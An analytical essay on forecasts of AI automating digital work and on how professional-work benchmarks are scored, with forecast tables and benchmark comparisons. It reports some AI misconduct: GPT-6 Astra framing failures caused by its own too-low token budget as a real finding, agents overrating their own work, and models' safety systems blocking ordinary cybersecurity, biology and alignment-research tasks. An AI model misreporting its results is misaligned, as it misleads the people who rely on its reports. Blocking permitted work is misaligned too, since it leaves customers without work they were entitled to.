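In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when they expected high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. It asked others when they expected full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of that by 2116.

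Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because the researchers told respondents to think about what would be feasible. One plausible explanation is that "task" brings to mind something self-contained, such as translating a page, while "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a manager with responsibilities that are hard to list. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because people who answered the question about occupations had first thought about several particular jobs.

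News also changes these answers a lot. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey, which researchers had completed before ChatGPT came out. Both dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem of wording remains. A forecaster who wants a date for "most digital work" could plausibly cite either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey.

Readers can also mistake what a survey measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported 23% for a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute first presented this as the scenario's probability, but it had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that the scenario best matched reality. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate can still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. A blogger called titotal explained the mistake, and the institute corrected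 it.

### Forecasts that came too early

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 11 predictions it follows, and only one of those had come true. The four that failed were Musk's, Amodei's about code, Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The verdict on Altman's forecast is debatable. Anthropic was already earning over $500 million a year from its coding agent by September 2025, so people were clearly using some agents for work. But according to Mousicos, Altman admitted in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off".

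In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own numerical predictions from *AI 2027* and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. One of the larger errors was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes faults in real software. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also predicted too high a score, expecting 88% by the end of the year, when the result was 81%.

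### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. On average, the superforecasters put the probability at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

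Forecasters then underestimated harder mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed its expert panel in August and September 2025 on the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

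Panellists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is a rate of 4% a year, or about 9% between the survey and the end of 2027. The median expert's forecast of 10% was therefore barely above the historical rate for mathematicians working without AI. Other panellists expected the problems to need deep conceptual breakthroughs that current AI couldn't make. Panellists with high forecasts relied on recent test results and the fact that computers can check proofs.

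Metaculus users forecast an even later date, partly because of their question's rules. In mid-2026, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. The rules require the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so the forecast includes publishing delays as well as the time needed to find a proof.

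Forecasts about software can go out of date just as quickly. In its spring 2026 survey, the institute asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability. When the survey opened, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

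The same result shows why Schrittwieser's prediction for mid-2026 is hard to score. A three-hour horizon at 80% success is well short of a working day, but horizons at 50% success are usually several times longer, so he was probably right by that standard.

Even the AI Futures Project has sometimes underestimated how fast AI would advance. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

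Forecasters have tended to predict AI's effects on jobs too early and its progress on problems with checkable answers too late, but there are exceptions in both directions. SWE-bench Verified has checkable answers, yet respondents to one survey overestimated AI's scores on it. The same respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue in 2025, which is a measure of use, by a factor of about two.

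### The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. The six months ended in September 2025. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's own code contributions that September.

If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was wrong by September 2025, and a figure for one AI company can't show that his prediction has since come true. If he meant code at Anthropic, the filing shows that what he expected within six months took at most 18, since the company may have passed 90% before September 2026. His record is consistent with an accurate forecast of direction and a poor forecast of timing.

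According to the filing, each Anthropic engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would be 44/45, or about 98%. If Claude's share is 90%, they could be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as before. The real figure is surely lower, but Claude's share can be high because of a large increase in total code, without AI replacing much of what people used to write.

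Writing code is also only part of the work. AI writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, but by the company's own estimate, which Patel cites, Claude led just over 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

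For the model question, "AI writes 90% of the code" is therefore weak evidence that AI does 90% of a programmer's job better than the programmer. It does suggest that most of the AI-written code is of some use, because firms would not otherwise keep so much of it.

### Incentives and selective memory

Executives who predict that AI will soon do office work also sell AI to do it. In the interview where he made his 18-month prediction, Suleyman also talked about Microsoft building its own leading models and every institution being able to design an AI to suit its needs. A prediction that this will happen soon gives customers a reason to buy early and investors a reason to keep paying for computing power.

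Other forecasters have interests too. In the post that gives their new dates, Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, and early dates make that appeal more urgent. Kapoor and colleagues set out their position while launching a research organisation to study what holds AI back, which has more to study if AI faces more obstacles. Podcasters and bloggers gain followers from a dramatic change of mind.

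Ignoring a forecast for this reason alone would be a mistake. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said the company was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem with a team of mathematicians, perhaps within 12 to 18 months. Many of the panellists who gave low forecasts ignored this statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. The solution came about two months after the 18 months ended, although OpenAI reached it first. People inside the laboratories see results before everyone else, and this can outweigh their reasons to exaggerate.

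A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interest deserves extra attention. Erdil works for a company that would benefit from excitement about AI, yet his median is 2040. Patel had publicly argued for a longer timeline, so giving a shorter one meant admitting he had changed his mind.

People remember the record selectively, with critics recalling Musk's missed deadlines and enthusiasts recalling that hardly anybody expected an Olympiad gold medal. AI Forecast Ledger tracks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average, so its score of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. It would also be unfair to judge the expert panel by the Millennium Prize question alone, because some of the events that a well-calibrated panel rates at 10% will happen, and the ones that don't rarely make the news.

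The remedy is to score every numerical prediction a forecaster has made. Lifland and Kokotajlo published all of theirs in a spreadsheet, including some that make them look bad. Even so, the result depends on choices such as which trajectory to compare progress with. Progress in METR's time horizon ran at 66% of the pace in the graph Lifland and Kokotajlo originally published, but that graph contained an error. Progress ran at 104% of the pace their model actually implied.

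### How much weight each kind of forecaster earns

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds none of them especially reliable, although all five have moved their dates earlier in recent years. Adopting any one group's date would be unwise.

Panels of experts and superforecasters deserve the most weight because they answer questions with written rules and have less to gain from a striking answer. Large groups also have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, in which predicted probabilities broadly matched what happened. But forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased, and panels forecasting AI have repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred. The latest AGI survey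 also predates the results of autumn 2026.

Teams that publish a model and grade it come next. We can see why they changed their minds and correct for their errors. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) recounts Kokotajlo's dated predictions, which go back to 2021. But one new report can move these teams' forecasts by a year or more. Individual analysts such as Patel and Erdil are most useful for their arguments, because few have enough settled forecasts to judge.

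Executives' predicted dates deserve little weight, but they can still be useful after a correction. If progress runs at 75% of the predicted pace, events take a third longer. Amodei's prediction about code took up to three times as long to come true as he had allowed. Multiplying Suleyman's 18 months by these factors gives 24 to 54 months, or February 2028 to August 2030. The deadline in the model question falls within that range.

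The table below gives a starting probability for the model question, based on these judgements. None of the groups has answered that question, so the second column contains estimates of what each would say. The panels' figure is well above their implied chance of AGI by 2029 because the standard in the model question is much lower.

| Kind of forecaster | Chance of "yes" by the end of 2029 | Weight | Contribution |
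|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and superforecaster panels | 30% | 40% | 12.0 points |
| Teams that publish and grade a model | 75% | 30% | 22.5 points |
| Individual analysts | 55% | 25% | 13.8 points |
| Executives | 90% | 5% | 4.5 points |
| Total | | 100% | about 53% |

Another forecaster could reasonably choose different numbers. If the panels would actually say 15%, the total falls to about 47%. If the panels and the modelling teams swap weights, the total rises to about 57%. A forecaster who knew nothing about the tests of present performance could therefore start at roughly even odds.

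## Reading the tests of present performance

Those even odds don't account for what AI can do now, and published test results on this seem to conflict. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of the tasks in GDPval. The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. In both tests people compared the AI's work with a professional's, and both results are probably about right for the tasks they cover.

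### The five main tests

GDPval covers the widest range of office work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI chose the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, then the best-paid, mainly digital occupations within each. Each of the 44 occupations has 30 tasks. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. In another, a government employee answers an email about a retirement savings plan.

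The best model scored 47.6%, counting ties, when OpenAI released the test in September 2025. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore leads by three points if ties count and by ten if they don't. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties because the human's work on some tasks, such as a correct answer about a savings plan, leaves little room for improvement.

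Both models are now several generations old. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives scores on many tests of professional work but not on GDPval. Current models would presumably beat 74%, but GDPval was already close to saturation in February, with scores getting too high to separate good models from better ones.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on freelance work that clients had already paid for. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specific instruments, which took 30 hours. Freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours per project. Human judges compare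 the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's deliverable to be at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or six projects out of 240. By early 2026 the record was 4.2%, or ten projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives results from July 2026 for three newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. The Center developed the test with the data company Scale AI.

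Many news reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that American export controls interrupted the testing after 218 of the 240 projects. The 16.1% represents 35 successes out of 218, and would have fallen to 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. The newer figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the Center has probably finished the test since. The difference hardly matters, because the margin of error with 240 projects runs from about 12% to 21%.

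APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes an expert about two hours. The agent has to find what it needs in a deliberately cluttered file system. In a task about whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, for instance, the folders also contain another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe. About 90% of the tasks end in a written answer, which an AI model checks against a list of facts. Because the score doesn't compare the agent with a person, we can't use the top result in February 2026, 30% for Claude Opus 4.6, to work out how far the model was behind a banker or a lawyer.

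The Epoch Automation Reports, in which Epoch AI tests models on its own work, are much smaller but closer to ordinary employment. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

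The leaders' average score in October 2026 was 65%, as mentioned earlier. In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard for employees, nor did four others. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so doing well on benchmarks in general wasn't enough to meet the standard.

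Eleven tasks is a small sample, so a model able to pass a fifth of such tasks would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹). The tasks also all come from Epoch, a research organisation with demanding editors, and a firm that needs routine reports might accept work that Epoch would send back.

Agents' Last Exam is the largest of the five. The University of California, Berkeley, developed it with more than 300 experts, and it has over 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, including finance, law and manufacturing. In the summer 2026 results, GPT-5.5 led with 24.0% and Fable 5 came third with 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that every agent scored zero on the hardest group of tasks.

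| Test | Where the tasks come from | What the score measures | Top scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks | Share of blind comparisons in which experts rate the AI's work as good as or better than a professional's | 47.6% (September 2025), 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 past freelance projects | Share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
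| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote 480 tasks | Performance against a list of facts, checked by an AI model | 30% (February 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work | Share of Epoch's requirements that the work meets | 65% (October 2026); no model met the employee standard in October or November |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts in 55 occupations supplied more than 1,500 tasks | Success on professional tasks | 24.0% (Berkeley, summer 2026), 59.3% (OpenAI, September 2026) |

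### Two sets of scores for Agents' Last Exam

Most of the apparent rise in the last row of the table, from about one task in four to well over half in a few months, isn't progress in AI. Fable 5 scored 22.0% in Berkeley's results and 48.7% in OpenAI's, a difference of almost 27 points that came from a change in how the test was run or scored. OpenAI gives 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Astra is only about 11 points ahead of Fable 5 when both scores come from OpenAI.

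OpenAI's table has no note explaining the difference. It could come from a better scaffold, more time, a different selection of tasks or more generous marking. OpenAI says it gives partial credit on another test in the same table, so it may have done so here too. It also says in its general notes that each score is the highest a model reached at any effort setting. Favouritism towards its own models is a poor explanation, since a competitor's model gained so much.

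We can still make a rough comparison by assuming that the change of method affected every model as it did Fable 5. If it multiplied all scores by the same factor, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 27% in Berkeley's version. If it multiplied the odds of success by the same factor, the figure would be about 30%. Both are higher than the summer's leading score of 24.0%, but by much less than the gap between the headline scores. Forecasters measuring progress should compare models across two tables only if at least one model appears in both.

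### How the same model can score 71% and 2.5%

GDPval and the RLI both use human judges to compare the AI's work with a professional's, and both count equal quality as a success, so differences in judging can't explain much of the gap between their results. But the work they test is very different. GDPval's tasks mostly involve text, spreadsheets and slides. The RLI includes only projects whose results judges can inspect by eye or ear, which favours 3D models, video, music and product design. AI models are generally weaker at these than at text.

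RLI projects also give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose an AI has a 97% chance of meeting each requirement of a task, independently of the others. It will meet them all 74% of the time if there are 10 requirements (0.97¹⁰), but only 5% of the time if there are 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). These figures are close to the top scores on GDPval and the RLI, respectively, in February 2026, so an AI with the same skill at each step could produce both results.

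The amount of work can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on RLI projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the freelancers' hours increased. Models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Hours are an imperfect measure of how many things can go wrong, but the result suggests that the kind of work matters more than its length, at least in this test.

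Test-makers also choose how hard their tests are. Mercor used AI models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how far this made the tasks unlike normal work. The research firm SemiAnalysis went further with GDPx, released in November 2026. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields where the firm thinks the most capable models will matter most, such as chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, and deliberately leave out government and property. When GDPx was released, the best model scored 12%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

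Kan and colleagues argue that a test should concentrate on work for which firms would pay for the best model. That makes sense for tracking the frontier of AI, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. But it is the wrong selection of work for a forecast about most digital work, because most paid hours go to work less specialized than chip design. An AI could score 19.3% on GDPx and still do an ordinary office's paperwork very well.

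For the same reason, averaging scores across the tests makes no sense. In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the RLI. Their average, 36%, doesn't show that AI could do any particular kind of work 36% of the time.

### One piece of work under two rules

One task helps explain the two Epoch results, 65% of requirements met and no acceptable work. The task was to carry out a pilot experiment on AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text the models could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

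That mistake is real, but the marking scheme below is invented.

| Requirement | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a clear research question | 10 | Yes |
| Chooses suitable models and test problems | 15 | Yes |
| Provides code that runs without errors | 15 | Yes |
| Calculates and charts the results correctly | 15 | Yes |
| Records every run and its cost | 10 | Yes |
| Gives the models enough room to answer | 15 | No |
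| Draws conclusions that the data support | 20 | No |

With partial credit, the experiment scores 65 out of 100. Under an acceptance rule it fails, however good the rest is, because its main finding is false. The models ran out of room on the problems they were said to be unable to solve. Somebody at Epoch would have to notice this, raise the limit, rerun at least a fifth of the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

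The two failed requirements also have a single cause. An agent that set a sensible limit would probably have met both and scored 100%. So, as Hong and colleagues point out, a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the task. The missing 35% may depend on one correct decision, or it may be the hardest part of the job. In Epoch's tests, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

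A side-by-side comparison like GDPval's could give yet another result. If the human's experiment had a sensible limit but ugly charts and a confusing summary, a judge who didn't check the settings might well prefer the AI's version. Comparisons depend on what the judges notice and how good the competing work is. Brand and Burnham say that little is known about what GDPval and the RLI do to make judges think like paying customers and look beyond presentation.

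Acceptance is the stricter rule, but it doesn't measure how useful rejected work can be. Suppose a researcher needs 40 hours to run the experiment alone and 10 hours to check and repair the AI's version. The AI has saved 30 hours, even though its acceptance rate is zero. But if nobody spots a mistake in the AI's version, Epoch publishes a false claim, which is worse than having no experiment.

An average rubric score also doesn't show how the points are spread across tasks. Epoch's leaders scored 65% but got something wrong on every task. As such scores improve, the share of tasks done acceptably can stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly, because many tasks reach the required standard at about the same time.

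A forecaster should check which scoring rule produced a score before comparing it with anything. GDPx normally gives no partial credit in law and finance. Because those tasks were difficult, Kan and colleagues also published a ranking with partial credit, which better distinguishes between models but is less informative about whether a client could use the work.

### What makes AI look worse than it is

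Weak scaffolds are the best-known problem. In the first RLI tests, the agents had one hour to do work that had taken people 29 hours on average, and their computers had little of the relevant software. The developers later allowed much more time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the poor setup was not the main reason for the low scores.

For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety used Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, and let them view a screen, click and type. The agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. A separate agent, the critic, opened the finished files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent them back for more work until it approved them or the budget ran out. Agents tend to overrate their own work, and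 the Center found that the critic improved results.

The new models and the new setup arrived together, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from better models. This matters less for forecasting what a well-prepared agent can do, because the customer will get both. It is a bigger problem for extending the trend, since a large improvement in the setup may not happen again every year.

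The spending limit also differed between models. It was usually $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5 because its price for processing text is higher. Clients had paid freelancers about $600 per project on average, so even the higher limit was a quarter of the human price, well below the half that the model question allows.

APEX-Agents may have a similar weakness. Its scaffold offers 79 tools, many of which only repackage standard software the models already know how to use. The agent has to learn the new versions and manage which of them it has available. Brand and Burnham suspect an ordinary coding agent would do better.

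Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also have lower overall GDPx scores because their safety systems sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment research. Kan and colleagues see a case for counting these refusals and a case for leaving them out. Which is right depends on the forecast. A refusal is weak evidence of whether a model has the skill, but it leaves the customer without the work. The model question is about agents that the public can buy, so refusals should count as failures there.

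A test can also become harder as AI improves because its makers remove the tasks that AI has learned to do. Epoch dropped a basic chart task that Fable 5.1 now usually passes. If Epoch had kept it as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had passed, the acceptance rate in October would have been one in twelve, or 8%, instead of zero. Over several years, such removals could hide most of the progress. A forecaster can correct for this by keeping a list of these removed tasks and counting them as successes.

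Giving the AI a single attempt at a written task can understate or overstate how well it would do in real work. In real work a client looks at a draft and asks for changes, which would help the AI correct its mistakes. But a written task also spares the AI the earlier conversation in which a worker finds out what the client wants, and clients often don't know until they see something they dislike.

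### What makes AI look better than it is

That written task also usually includes everything the worker needs, and in GDPval and the RLI it includes very little else. This is fairly realistic for freelancers, who often receive instructions and files from a stranger, but less so for employees. Even APEX-Agents, with its cluttered folders, leaves out the wider business around the task. Test-makers also remove personal and confidential information from the files, which can make the data simpler.

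More than half of the GDPval tasks involve research, and about 5% require the worker to write from a point in time that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, as though that period were still ahead. An AI that can look up what happened on the internet has an advantage over the professional who wrote the original. But the effect on the total score is small. Even if the AI won all of these tasks and would have lost every one without hindsight, its score would fall only from 74% to 69%.

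RLI projects were real commissions, so the freelancer's finished work is sometimes online. The developers block the pages they know about, but copies can survive in archives or on other sites. Brand and Burnham expect the overall effect to be small, because most of the projects aren't public and few depend on a particular web page.

An AI can also see the answers during training if the tasks are public. All 480 APEX-Agents tasks are public, compared with 220 of the 1,320 in GDPval and 10 of the 240 in the RLI. Even a company that isn't cheating may train a model on text that contains copies of the tasks, or on similar exercises because customers care about the results. Hong and colleagues compare this with preparing a student for a particular entrance exam, which raises the student's score more than their general ability.

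### AI judges

The largest measured error in the five tests came from replacing human judges with an AI. Human marking is slow and expensive, especially when a judge has to open a 3D model or watch a video, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to do it. The agent opened both deliverables in the proper programs, inspected them as a client would and decided whether to accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the agent's acceptance threshold until its overall result for four earlier models was about 3%, in line with the human judges' 3.3%. It then tried the agent on two models not used in the adjustment.

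| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Projects accepted by humans | Projects accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 15 | about 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 20 | about 45 |

The AI judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. Even if it accepted every GPT-5.5 project that the humans did, 28 of its 43 acceptances, or about two in three, would still be mistakes by the humans' standard.

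The judge had the same gaps in skill as the workers it was judging. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model to discover this, and current agents have trouble operating 3D modeling software.

Judging probably gets harder as models improve. Almost any judge can reject work with missing files or broken geometry, but as the work gets better, more of the failures look convincing until somebody checks the details. The Center had adjusted the AI judge to be accurate on average for older models, and the judge then passed too much of the work of better ones. A forecaster who relied on it would have seen a rise from about 3% to 18.8%, while human judges found a rise from 3.3% to 8.3%.

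The only safe correction is to have people mark a sample of each new model's work. Dividing every AI-judged score by two or three wouldn't work, because the error was close to zero for one group of models and large for the next. AI judges are more useful for ranking models. The Center's judge ranked them in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical orders.

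How much an AI judge distorts a result depends on what it has to check. In APEX-Agents it checks a written answer for particular facts, which is far easier than inspecting an animation, and Brand and Burnham consider the method reasonable there. For GDPval, OpenAI built an automated grader that agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. That small gap doesn't show whether the grader's errors favour AI. If they mostly do, they will bias the result even over a thousand tasks, whereas random disagreements between experts would largely cancel out.

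The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the deliverables of different AI models. The comparisons produce chess-style ratings that show which models do better. Because the comparisons include no human work, the ratings can't show whether any model is as good as a professional. Someone who sees a "GDPval" score should check which version it comes from.

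### Which results count most for the model question

GDPval is the closest match to the model question in breadth and in its blind comparison with people. But it gives every occupation 30 tasks, however many people the occupation employs, and it favours well-paid occupations. It also records which deliverable the expert preferred but not how much more that deliverable was worth, so it can't settle a question about average value.

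The RLI is better evidence about what clients will pay for, but it concentrates on video, music and 3D design, which are a small part of paid digital work, so its 15.8% is probably too pessimistic for digital work as a whole. Epoch's tests come closest to an employee's situation, but they use the standard of a selective research organisation, which is higher than the model question's standard of a typical professional's work. APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam add evidence about difficult professional tasks, but neither shows whether a typical professional would have done better.

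The best AI models in late 2026 probably win most comparisons with professionals on documents and calculations for which the worker has all the material. They probably still lose most comparisons on complex visual work and on research that requires much judgement. If somebody ran the model question's test today, the answer seems somewhat more likely to be "no" than "yes". Experts who reject a piece of work would also put a low value on it. At Epoch, even the best models' work needed repairs every time.

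## Extending the trend

Today's AI would probably fail the model question's test, but a later AI could pass it by the end of 2029 if progress is fast enough. To estimate how fast progress will be, forecasters fit a curve to past scores and extend it. The choice of curve can greatly affect the forecast. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in the eight months to July 2026. Depending on the curve, the projected score reaches 50% in December 2026 or not until spring 2028.

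### Three curves through the same two scores

The score grew 6.3-fold in eight months, or about 26% a month. If it keeps growing at that rate, the further 3.2-fold increase it needs would take five months.

The odds of success rose by 28% a month, from 1:39 to about 1:5.3. If they keep rising at that rate, they will reach 1:1 in just under seven months. Forecasters call this a steady rise in the log-odds, because multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to their logarithm.

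If the score instead keeps gaining about 1.7 points a month, the remaining 34 points will take almost 21 months.

| What stays constant | Monthly change | Reaches 50% | Early December 2026 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the score | +26% | December 2026 | 50% | impossible (over 100%) |
| Growth of the odds | +28% | January 2027 | 39% | nearly 100% |
| Points gained | +1.7 points | March 2028 | 24% | 86% |

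A score that grows by 26% a month passes 100% in March 2027, so that growth rate can't last for long. A better default for a percentage is to assume that its odds grow at a steady rate. The score then never goes over 100%, and the assumption fits a test with a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. Assuming that the score rises by the same number of percentage points each month has less theoretical support, but it gives a useful cautious forecast.

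The February 2026 score is a partial check on the three curves. A steady-points line through the two end scores puts the record at about 9% that month, and the other two curves put it at a little over 6%. The actual record was 4.2%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 7.5%. This counts against the steady-points line, but chance could explain why the other two curves were too high. The record also grew unevenly, by about 14% a month before February and almost 40% a month afterwards.

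The starting score is also uncertain. It is based on six successful projects, and its margin of error runs from about 1% to 5%. Even with the multiplying curve, that uncertainty alone widens the five-month figure to a range of three and a half to eight and a half months.

A later score would help to choose between the curves, but the newest record on the test's leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, is still July's 15.8%. In February 2026, users of the prediction site Manifold gave about even odds that the record would be above 30% by the end of the year. Whether such a forecast comes true depends partly on how often somebody runs the benchmark. If nobody publishes a new result in time, Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* will settle at 15.8%, in a range that users had given a 20% chance.

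### How much of the rise came from the setup

Scores on the RLI began rising faster just when the testers changed how they ran the agents. They added the critic agent and the 24-hour limit, and raised the spending cap from $30 per project, according to Scale AI, to $150 for Fable 5.

Some of these changes can help only once. According to Scale AI, 36% of the failed projects in the first tests had missing or unfinished parts, such as videos that stopped too early, and 18% had technical faults, such as empty or corrupt files. A critic that opens every file should catch most of these problems. After that, further gains must come from better work, and poor quality was already the most common reason for failure, at 46%.

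If half of the rise in log-odds came from the new setup, and the setup doesn't improve again, the wait for 50% would double, from just under seven months to more than 13. If the score instead rises by the same number of points each month, the wait under the same assumption would be 41 months, until December 2029. Nobody knows the real share, but one could find out by running an older model in the new setup. If Claude Opus 4.6, which set the February record, scored 7% there, the setup would account for a little over a third of the rise in log-odds since then.

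Spending can't keep growing at this pace either. Another fivefold increase would raise the cap from $150 to $750, more than the average price of the human work ($633). Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so on a typical project Fable 5 could already spend more than half the human price, which is the limit in the model question. Actual spending was presumably lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose the caps so that few projects would reach them.

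### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids one problem with percentages, because task length has no upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

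GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. This is the time the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success varied among tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used that trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours, and extending the trend gave a little under 20. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the result would be below about 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released only two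 and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

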